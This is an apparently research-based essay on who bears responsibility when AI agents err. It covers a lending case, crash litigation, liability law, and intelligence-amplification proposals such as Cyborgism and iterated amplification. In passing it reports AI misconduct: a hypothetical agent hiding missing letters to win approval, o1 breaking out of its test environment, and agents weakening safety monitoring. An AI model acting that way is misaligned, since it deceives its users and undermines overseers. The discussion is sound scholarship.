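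Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. A bank that deliberately used its agent to turn away members of an ethnic group would also have the agent under such control. This helps in assigning blame, since it is clear in both cases who deserves it.

The main objection is that the conditions are hard to measure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how responsive a system has to be, such as whether 92% is enough. Nor do they say which reasons are relevant or whose reasons count, and the officer, the bank and the applicant may disagree about both. The word "reasons" could also mean either what someone actually has in mind or what counts for or against a decision. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) sets out to remove an ambiguity in the account so that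 designers can apply it. It is just as hard to measure whether someone is "in a position to understand" a system that its own developers can't fully explain.

A bank can avoid part of this problem by writing down the reasons that must affect a decision, setting a required score for each and asking staff to predict how the agent will treat sample files. The required scores would still be moral judgements, but applying the conditions roughly is better than dropping them. A precise measure can still fail to measure what matters, as the entropy-based share does when it gives the maximum score to an officer who decides by tossing a coin.

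### Supervisor, organisation or machine

Philosophers also disagree about who in a human-AI team is responsible. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people should think of most such teams as human-supervised collaborations. The machine pursues goals that people gave it, and they can watch, correct and stop it. Supervisors already answer for subordinates without controlling everything they do, so Danaher reads Nyholm as offering a way to hold people responsible for a machine's action even when they don't control its immediate causes.

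Nyholm's view works well for a developer who gives a coding agent a task, can stop it at any point and decides whether to use the result. It works less well for the loan officer, who didn't choose the agent's goals and can't change how it searches. The manager who can do those things is the real supervisor. The view is therefore most convincing when "the human" means whoever has a supervisor's powers, who may not be the person working most closely with the machine.

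The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible as an agent in its own right. Their strongest argument is that a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers review the applicant's file, and the bank's rule is to refuse if a debt is both unpaid and serious.

| Manager | Is the debt unpaid? | Would it be serious enough? | Would this manager refuse? |
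|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the bank votes on each question and applies its rule, it refuses the loan, although two of the three managers would have approved it. The refusal results from how the bank combines their views, so blaming the managers individually would miss what went wrong. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options and controls which it takes. The bank meets these conditions. It can also pay compensation and change its procedures, and it will still exist after the staff involved have left.

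The officer and the agent are less likely to form a group agent, because they can't change the rules they work under. Holding the bank responsible also has a drawback, since the bank might pay a fine while the manager who skipped the tests keeps a bonus. *Find the Gap* warns that modern organisations often leave their human members out of reach of the people those organisations harm. The bank's responsibility should therefore add to that of its staff, not replace it.

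List extended the argument to machines in 2021. If a company can be responsible without a human mind, an AI system that met the same conditions could be responsible too. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends a more limited claim, that some systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. This claim is strongest when a system's conduct seems to come from its own priorities. If the lending agent hid missing letters because it had learned that officers approve tidy files faster, it would be more accurate to say that the agent put approval above accuracy than that the officer misused it.

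That description would help a developer find the fault, but it would do little for the applicant. The agent has no money to pay him, and it may not even be the same agent after the next update. The developer might also wrongly use the agent's guilt as an excuse. Kiener stresses that one party's share of responsibility doesn't have to shrink because another party is responsible too. In the refused loan, the agent only stopped searching early, which is weak evidence that it had a blameworthy priority.

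In the loan case, the organisational view helps the applicant most, because it holds the bank responsible and the bank can correct the mistake. Under the supervisory view, the manager who should have noticed the fault is also responsible. The officer's remaining responsibility depends on what the bank allowed her to do.

### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

According to the matching principle, nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority or ability. David Woods, one of the engineers behind human-centred automation, described the double bind of people who must answer for a result they lack the authority to change. In 2012, Frank Flemisch and co-authors set out how responsibility, authority and ability should fit together when people and automation share control. Matthias similarly says that an operator with less control bears less responsibility. He excuses a technician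 who loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

The principle applies both to assigning duties and to judging people afterwards. However, it sets only an upper limit on responsibility. A bank could satisfy it by giving nobody any responsibility, which would create the gap the principle is supposed to avoid. It therefore also needs a rule that whoever holds authority must answer for how they use it.

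Suppose an officer may overrule the agent on any file but has only 90 seconds for each, so she decides 300 files in a working day of seven and a half hours. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, she could review only 37 files a day. She has the authority to catch the missing letter, but she can't check every file properly and still meet her target.

She is still responsible for catching what someone can catch in 90 seconds, such as a file that belongs to a different applicant. She should also tell her manager that the pace makes proper review impossible, unless that is already obvious. But it would be unfair to blame her for the missing letter. Most of the blame belongs to the manager, who set the pace and had the authority and ability to change it. It would be fair to blame her if she had been free to set difficult files aside for a longer look and never did.

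A second officer works under the same limit but knew about it when she took the job. Like the drunk driver, she seems fully responsible, since she chose to put herself in a position where she couldn't do her duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a closer case, in which a pilot is supposed to check a cockpit's systems before relying on them. If he doesn't check them and later finds that they prevent him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible because he failed to check.

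But they add that the pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and may not be at fault if those people let him down. The officer knew how long she would have for each file. She may not have known that the agent leaves out letters, or that 90 seconds was too short to notice when it did. The bank had a duty to make both facts easy to find out. She may also have needed the job, and if she had turned it down, someone else would probably have processed the same files at the same speed.

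Her agreement does make her responsible for helping the bank present a formality as a safeguard, if she marks each file "reviewed" while knowing she hasn't reviewed it. She can avoid that without extra time by refusing to use the word or by reporting the problem. She deserves more blame if she was senior enough to negotiate the pace, or if she had another good job offer and didn't care what happened to applicants. None of this excuses the manager, because agreeing to the time limit didn't give her more time to read each file.

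## Who gets the blame and the liability

It may be fairest to blame the manager who set the officer's pace, but people who hear about a failure often look first at whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, someone with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

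### The nearest human

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct this by lowering the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

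French investigators listed the warnings, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. In a typical story, CNN waited until the second half to report that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Similarly, a US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. For certification, the autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed.

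The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover. She argues that they got more blame than their control over the situation justified. That is plausible, but she relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her paper can't show how common the pattern is.

Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error caused a radiation machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign of the error except patients' reports of pain. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. By that reasoning, a loan officer should be less likely than a pilot to take the blame,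 because unfair lending usually comes to light slowly, through complaints and audits.

### Blame in a lending team

Experiments on a nearly identical situation suggest she may not be safe. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which people read that an audit had held a two-member bank lending team responsible for a mistake. Participants weren't told which member had caused it. One member was a human employee, and the other was either an AI system or a human colleague. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two, where 100 assigned all of it to the employee.

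| Participants | The team's mistake | Who the employee was | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 602, in two groups | Falsified client finances | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 296 | Loans that clients couldn't repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
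| 601, in two groups | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The employee received 7 to 13 more points when the teammate was an AI. This increase appeared even when participants judged themselves, and it was about the same for a filing error as for falsified finances.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to people seeing an AI as less free to choose what it does and so holding the human more responsible. In the second study, a statistical analysis linked 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average effect to ratings of autonomy, which leaves more than half unexplained. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have rated the AI as less free because they had already blamed the employee. The researchers found no sign that the effect came from feeling threatened by AI or from thinking that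 AI lacks a mind.

The researchers did not preregister the studies, and the participants, recruited online, only imagined the cases. A real officer who might lose her job has much more reason to blame the agent. Participants also disagreed with each other. In the first study, people with an AI teammate still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility on average, but their answers varied more than those of people with a human teammate (standard deviations of 33 and 24 points, respectively).

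Other studies have found that people readily blame the machine, sometimes more than they would blame a person for the same error. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that most of that work treats the person and the AI as separate, or treats the person as only a recipient of the AI's output. The question is also different, because someone can think an AI's mistake is worse than a person's and still think the employee working with the AI should have caught it. In these lending stories nobody knew who had caused the harm, whereas the Therac-25 investigators did, and the human is probably most likely to be blamed when the evidence doesn't settle the cause.

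### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was in the driving seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Fox News reported that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to determine that she was moving into the car's path. The car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber's set-up disabled whenever the test software was driving. Elish cites an expectation that the Volvo's braking would otherwise have stopped the car in time.

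Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its safety drivers ineffectively, and not taking adequate measures against their complacency. The board's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

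Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and did not charge Uber. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used for work. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, so no jury in that dispute decided how much Uber was at fault.

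Uber paid money, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. The case only partly fits Elish's term "moral crumple zone", because Vasquez had a brake pedal and a duty to use it, which is more control than the term implies. But Uber had hired her to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and had done too little to help her.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

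In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's analysis, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). These percentages are judgements of comparative fault, not measurements like Douer and Meyer's. The jury valued the harm at $129 million, and Tesla owed a third of that, about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. That award required clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

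The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to stop paying attention by exaggerating what Autopilot could do. They also said the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The camera is a way to check on the person supervising the system, much like the measures against complacency that the NTSB found missing at Uber.

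In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the driver-assistance features. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with other business groups in support of Tesla, adds that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It says that more automatic braking would cause needless stops, and that carmakers will drop new safety features if juries punish them for not including more.

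The point about braking is fair, but it is a weak objection to a camera, which can't cause a collision by stopping the car. The argument about innovation also leaves out part of the plaintiffs' case. A car without Autopilot doesn't encourage its driver to look away, so a company that sells Autopilot has an extra reason to monitor the driver.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, or about $128 million.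 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in that case had been drinking and was a plaintiff, whereas Benavides Leon was a bystander. Two trials can't establish a rule, but an applicant a bank wrongly refuses is more like the bystander than the driver.

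### The law on AI agents in December 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan (2026) says in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that the statute assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it.

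AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. An injured person still has to prove an ordinary legal claim, and a defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. If the refused applicant sued both the bank and the agent's developer, neither could use the agent's independence as a defense under the statute, but the developer could still blame the bank's officer. The bank would gain less from blaming her, because employers are generally liable to outsiders for their employees' negligence at work.

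The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. American law is less settled because product liability there developed around physical goods, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out.

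Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The Tesla case shows why these powers matter. According to Electrek, Tesla denied having certain crash data, and the trial judge sanctioned the company after an outside researcher retrieved the data.

Unlike the Florida court, the directive also doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to a victim when a careless third party contributed to the harm. On the Miami jury's findings, a manufacturer in Europe would owe the victims full compensation and have to recover the driver's share from the driver. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and excludes purely financial loss and discrimination, so it would help a pedestrian injured by a defective car but not the applicant whose loan the bank refused.

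Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm rather than compensate for it. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

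Assessing individuals' creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so both articles will cover the lending desk. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

These articles come close to the principle that responsibility should match authority and ability, but they leave a lot to interpretation. A bank could install an override and a stop button and show its officers a slide about automation bias. An officer with 90 seconds for each file would have the tools the Act describes and still miss the letter. Much depends on whether regulators decide that "support" includes enough time. Regulators could also ask the bank how many planted errors its officers catch, which would be better evidence than a list of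 features.

### Gaps that remain

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026, Just Security) finds that essential gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do. The gaps matter more in the United States because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

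The lending agent shows why a model's developer can be hard to hold responsible. One company might train a general-purpose model, a second turn it into a lending agent, and the bank connect it to customers' files. If the agent skips a payslip check, the first company can say that it never designed the model for lending, and the second that it couldn't have foreseen the model's choice. Srinivasan describes a related gap in the EU AI Act, whose division of duties between providers and deployers fits poorly when an agent does things its original design didn't cover. The policy institute interface adds that when an agent's decisions are unpredictable, it is hard to show that the harm was preventable.

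### How liability affects oversight

The position paper *AI Agents & Liability* proposes asking who is best able to prevent a harm and what care is reasonable. At the lending desk, more than one organisation may be able to prevent it. Suppose the bank could prevent $400,000 of harm to applicants by spending $300,000 a year to give its officers enough time for each file. The developer could prevent another $500,000 by spending $100,000 to make the agent look for missing letters. Both measures would prevent more harm than they cost, but who takes them depends on who pays for the harm.

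| Who pays for the harm | Does the bank pay for more time? | Does the developer improve the search? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer | No, it saves nothing | No, it saves nothing |
| The bank | Yes, it saves $400,000 | Only if the bank insists or pays |
| The developer | Only if the developer insists or pays | Yes, it saves $500,000 |
| The bank and the developer, half each | No, it saves only $200,000 | Yes, it saves $250,000 |
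| Each for the harm it should have prevented | Yes, it saves $400,000 | Yes, it saves $500,000 |

Making the officer pay is the worst of these rules for oversight. She can't change the search or the number of files, and she couldn't afford the compensation. Personal liability makes more sense for something she controls, such as deliberately approving loans for friends. Prosecuting a safety driver may likewise discourage others from watching a phone at work, but it gives the company little reason to install a camera.

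If the bank pays, it has a reason to give officers more time and to choose a better agent. Applicants can also easily identify the bank, and it can usually pay. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* similarly argues that service providers should be liable because they are often best placed to compensate people. But a bank may not know that the agent leaves out letters, and a small bank may be unable to make a large developer fix it.

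A developer that has to pay for such faults has a strong reason to fix them, since one repair can help every bank that uses the agent. It has less control over how officers work, and might respond with a contract that requires a person to verify every file, whether or not anyone has time. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the vehicle to the manufacturer or software developer at certain levels of autonomy, as interface explains. This works well once the person no longer has to supervise, but it helps less below that threshold, as in the cases of Vasquez and McGee. It also gives companies a reason to market a system as just short of self-driving.

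Splitting the cost in fixed shares can weaken everyone's incentive to prevent harm, even if it sounds fair. An organisation that considers only money will take a precaution if it costs less than the organisation's share of the harm it prevents. Extra review time costs $300,000 and prevents $400,000 of harm, so the bank has to bear more than 75% of the harm from rushed reviews before the extra time pays for itself. The developer has to bear more than 20% of the harm from missing letters before preventing it pays for itself. If juries shift blame to the nearest human as readily as participants in the lending experiments did, the developer's share could fall below that threshold even when its software is at fault.

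Punitive damages can correct for this. For each dollar of harm in the *Benavides* case, Tesla would have paid 33 cents under the jury's split alone. Punitive damages raise that to about $1.88, or $1.32 under the limit that the three states want. Making a company pay more than the harm from a single crash can be justified because many injured people never sue, and a company that expects to pay for only some of the harm it causes will spend too little on preventing it. A court can't easily tell how large the correction should be.

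The rule in the table's last row gives both organisations the right incentive, and it resembles ordinary negligence law. This fits with *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), which argues that AI disrupts traditional legal categories less than many people assume. But a court has to work out which precaution would have prevented which harm, and the applicant shouldn't have to wait while the bank and the developer argue about it. The bank could compensate him first and then recover money from the developer if the search was at fault.

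Insurance would help ensure that money is available, but it can also remove the reason to be careful. If the bank pays the same premium whether or not its officers have time to read files, it gains nothing by spending $300,000 on them. An insurer could lower the premium for banks whose officers catch more planted errors. The insurer would need many test files to measure this reliably and would have little past data for pricing rare, very large losses.

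Any rule based on fault also needs records. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to act before serious harms force courts to improvise, by requiring systems that make agents' actions traceable. For the refused loan, the record should show which documents the agent requested and when it stopped looking. It should also show how many files the officer had to finish that day, because a log of only the agent's actions and her final click would make her look like the only person who made a decision.

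## The case for intelligence amplification as a route to safety

Liability decides who pays after an AI agent does something nobody wanted. Intelligence amplification would instead reduce reliance on such agents by raising human problem-solving ability, either with tools or by changing the brain. Its supporters hope that a more capable person will still have human aims, whereas a powerful AI agent might have aims of its own. The people who first proposed the idea, long before this worry arose, wanted better problem-solving rather than safety.

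### Three early proposals

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) started from machines that amplify power. A crane driver directs a heavy load by moving a handle, while the engine supplies the power to lift it. Ashby thought machines could amplify intelligence in the same way, because solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right answer from many possible ones, and a machine can amplify selection.

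One of his examples is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, or one bit, so a year of corrections takes 36,500 bits. If someone can design a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the thermostat does about 36 times as much selection in a year as went into its design. The extra selection comes from the environment, which continually supplies the temperature. Genes do something similar when they build a brain that can learn, since they could never specify everything an adult knows.

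*Intelligence Amplification*, Krippendorff's short dictionary entry based on Ashby's work, describes the usual design, in which one part of the system generates options and another selects among them by a criterion that comes from outside. The amplifier is useful because the designer need not know all the options, but this is also a risk. For example, if a bank supplied only the criterion "as few defaults as possible", the machine could reject every loan applicant.

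In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to think together in real time. He had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. A computer could do most of that. People would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, "at least in the early years". Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he expected the partnership to be an interim stage that might last 10 years or 500.

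In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out a research programme and illustrated it with an imagined architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The architect places the walls and windows, and the clerk calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart listed artifacts, language, methods and training as the means of augmentation, and wanted to improve them together. He proposed to pursue the quickest gains first, starting with tools for computer programmers, and to use the extra ability to pursue the next ones.

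### The safety argument

None of these three works presents amplification as a defence against dangerous AI. The argument that it could be one goes like this:

1. The person supplies the aims, and the tool supplies only ability.
2. The person's steering governs what the two do together.
3. Greater ability leaves the person's values intact.
4. So the combination is about as safe as the person.

Engelbart's clerk fits the argument well because it had no reason to prefer one building to another. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky argued that much more advanced AI could be like this. Gwern Branwen quotes him in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and disagrees. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool and an agent both work out which action would best achieve some result, but an agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to a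 person. Programmers can usually separate choosing an action from carrying it out, so Karnofsky expected that they could build very capable AI as a tool and that this would be far safer.

An AI that only gives advice can still do harm. Branwen points out that the AI's summary may omit a drawback that matters to people, and that users check its advice less as they come to trust it. The loan officer already faces both problems.

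### Language models without goals

*Cyborgism* (2023) is the fullest AI-based version of the proposal. It is written for researchers who want AI to help them solve the alignment problem but think building autonomous research assistants would bring the danger closer. It recommends human-machine teams, or "cyborgs", in which the machine has no goals.

The machine is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, with no further training as an assistant. It predicts what might come next, adds a sample of that to the text, and predicts again. *Cyborgism* calls such a model a simulator. It can continue a liar's speech or a physicist's lecture without having a goal for either, and it never makes a less accurate prediction to steer the text towards an outcome.

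*Cyborgism* argues that the habits that make base models poor assistants are useful to a person willing to steer them. Base models drift off topic, lose track of context, show little awareness of their real circumstances and give very different answers to the same prompt. A model that drifts is easy to redirect, and one that loses context can start afresh on a problem. If its answers vary widely, a few may be excellent, and a person can pick those out. Developers train these habits out of models, but *Cyborgism* objects that this training narrows what a model can produce and makes it more goal-directed.

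The researcher Janus built a program called Loom for working this way with the model GPT-3, and wrote an appendix about the process. Loom displays text as a branching tree. The model wrote several continuations, usually fewer than five but sometimes more than 100. Janus chose one and continued from it, branching again within about a paragraph. Janus wrote very little by hand and steered the text mostly by choosing. The largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300.

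*Cyborgism* openly discusses how its proposal could fail. The evidence that it works is mostly anecdotal, and Janus says that GPT-3 was too weak to contribute much directly to alignment research. The main benefit was a better understanding of how such models behave. *Cyborgism* also says that making a tool more useful without making it more like an agent is hard. It gives the example of a missile, whose accuracy improves with better aim and a better shape only up to a point, after which the designer has to let it steer itself.

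*Cyborgism* treats as its most serious risk that the same tools would help people who are trying to make AI more powerful. It suggests avoiding public demonstrations, keeping some tools secret and, if necessary, shutting the project down. But it expects these measures to work less well the more successful the tools are, because more people will want to use them. A method that speeds up safety research and AI development equally might leave less time for safety research without increasing how much of it gets done.

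### Who steers

*Cyborgism* claims that in a proper cyborg "the human is the only one steering". Ashby's measure gives a rough estimate of how much the person steers. A person who chooses one of five paragraphs contributes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Ashby puts a page of 5,000 words at about 50,000 bits, so a paragraph of 100 words has about 1,000, and the person's choice accounts for roughly 0.2% of those bits. Choosing one of 100 paragraphs would account for only about 0.7%.

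A small share doesn't refute the claim, since the crane driver supplies even less of the lifting power and still decides where the load goes. But the driver can put the load anywhere within reach, while Janus could choose only from what the model wrote. Suppose a loan officer drafts a lending policy by choosing among paragraphs written by a model, and 80% of the model's paragraphs are based on the assumption that freelancers are bad risks. If she has five options, the chance that all of them share the assumption is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 100 options, it is practically zero. If 99% of the model's paragraphs share the assumption, the chances are 95% with five options and 37% with 100. She can always write a sentence herself to correct the assumption, but only if she notices it.

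Readers of the proposal raised the same doubt. One said the most fundamental objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control over the cyborg they have joined. A defender of the project replied that its whole point is to find systems in which the human stays fully in control. That is a reasonable research aim, but the argument for safety requires that people already have that control. *Cyborgism* lists a better account of agency among its unfinished tasks, because without one, researchers could build a system in which the human isn't the source of agency.

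Another commenter thought the most likely failure was a pattern of goals that neither the person nor the machine had before. The commenter still expected cyborgs to be easier to align than AI in many ways, because problems would develop gradually, a person working with a machine that isn't an agent can't rapidly redesign themselves, and people have long experience with technologies that affect how they think.

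A third supported the project but argued that the claim about steering is false if stated without conditions. A model with no goals can write a character who has some, and that character's plans then shape the text. The person can delete the character, but until then the character does part of the steering.

The person choosing among continuations may also change. One user of a similar set-up described losing the sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and being hurt by what the characters said. Janus, who had experienced this too, replied that seeing many continuations at once helps because it shows how arbitrary each one is. But statements that felt true still affected Janus. Such statements are the most likely to change where a person steers the text, and showing alternatives helps least with them.

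So the claim is best understood as a matter of degree. Someone who branches every paragraph and knows the model's habits has far more control than someone who asks an agent for a finished report. But even the first person isn't the only influence on the result, and she may not be able to tell which of her choices the model prompted.

### Why tools become agents

Branwen doubts that people will keep using tools without goals, even if such tools are safer. The argument is partly economic. Drivers want to reach their destination, not read good directions to it, and a person who approves every step slows the process down, so users will tend to prefer a machine that acts on its own.

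Branwen also argues that being able to act makes a system more intelligent. A system that can decide which examples to learn from, how long to spend on a hard part of a problem and what to look up will learn more than one that has to take what it is given. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only after it began playing against itself, which let it explore positions that human games had never reached. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so in principle the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

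*Tools want to become agents* gives a related reason. Suppose the bank asks an advisory AI for the best way to clear its backlog with the resources it has. The AI is one of those resources, so an honest answer may be to let it make the loan decisions. A tool can therefore become an agent without being designed to seek power, if its user follows good advice.

These arguments predict what people will build, and they don't count against the claim that tools are safer. The predictions aren't conclusive either. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the change, and links to a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, who expects specialised tools to outcompete agents economically despite agents' advantages. *Cyborgism* describes the same pressure within its own project. Every choice a person makes in a program like Loom leaves a record of human steering, and a developer will be tempted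 to train a model on those records and remove the person.

The spread of agents in 2025 and 2026 fits Branwen's prediction better than Karnofsky's. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies want agents because their customers do. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers intended. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

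A coding agent works on the task its user gives it, so in one sense the person still supplies the aims. But the agent has to choose intermediate aims along the way, and these can go against what the user wants, as when OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. The tool used by Engelbart's clerk supplied only ability. Someone has to test whether that is also true of a current agent, and the answer may change with the next update. A bank can still restrict itself to software that only produces a score, but it then gives up whatever an agent would have done better.

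### Training an AI to match an amplified person

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use amplification to train an AI that will eventually work without the person. They start from the problem that people can't reliably judge answers to very hard questions, such as how to set economic policy, so rating an AI's answers isn't enough to train it. Training it on an easier measure, such as user satisfaction, could reward manipulation.

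Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a hard question and asks a series of smaller ones that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI learns to give that same answer by itself.

At the lending desk, a person might split "Should the bank make this loan?" into "Is the income steady?" and "Has the applicant repaid earlier debts?" The AI's first answers are random, so the person does all the work and the AI learns to match one person working alone. If she asks five smaller questions each time, the next version learns to match her working with five such helpers, which amounts to six people's thinking. The next two versions match 31 people and then 156. If all goes well, the final AI approximates what Christiano and colleagues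 call an "exponentially large team" of copies of the person.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a fixed program took the person's place in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues therefore say the results don't show whether people can split up real problems this way.

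In this method, aims still come from a person. Her choice of questions and the way she weighs the replies implicitly set the only standard for a good answer. Christiano and Amodei call this indirect supervision on OpenAI's website. The machine no longer supplies only ability, since the AI has to learn the aims along with the skill. The person steers only during training. The finished AI answers by itself and may reach its answers in a completely different way than she would.

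The person's own mind needn't change, so the question of whether enhancement alters her values becomes one of whether repeated copying preserves them. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing a serious distortion that later rounds didn't correct, the chance of at least one in 20 rounds would be about 18%. The AI also copies her omissions. If she never asks whether a letter is missing from the file, the AI learns to judge files without asking, and the next version learns from that one.

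### Whether greater ability changes values

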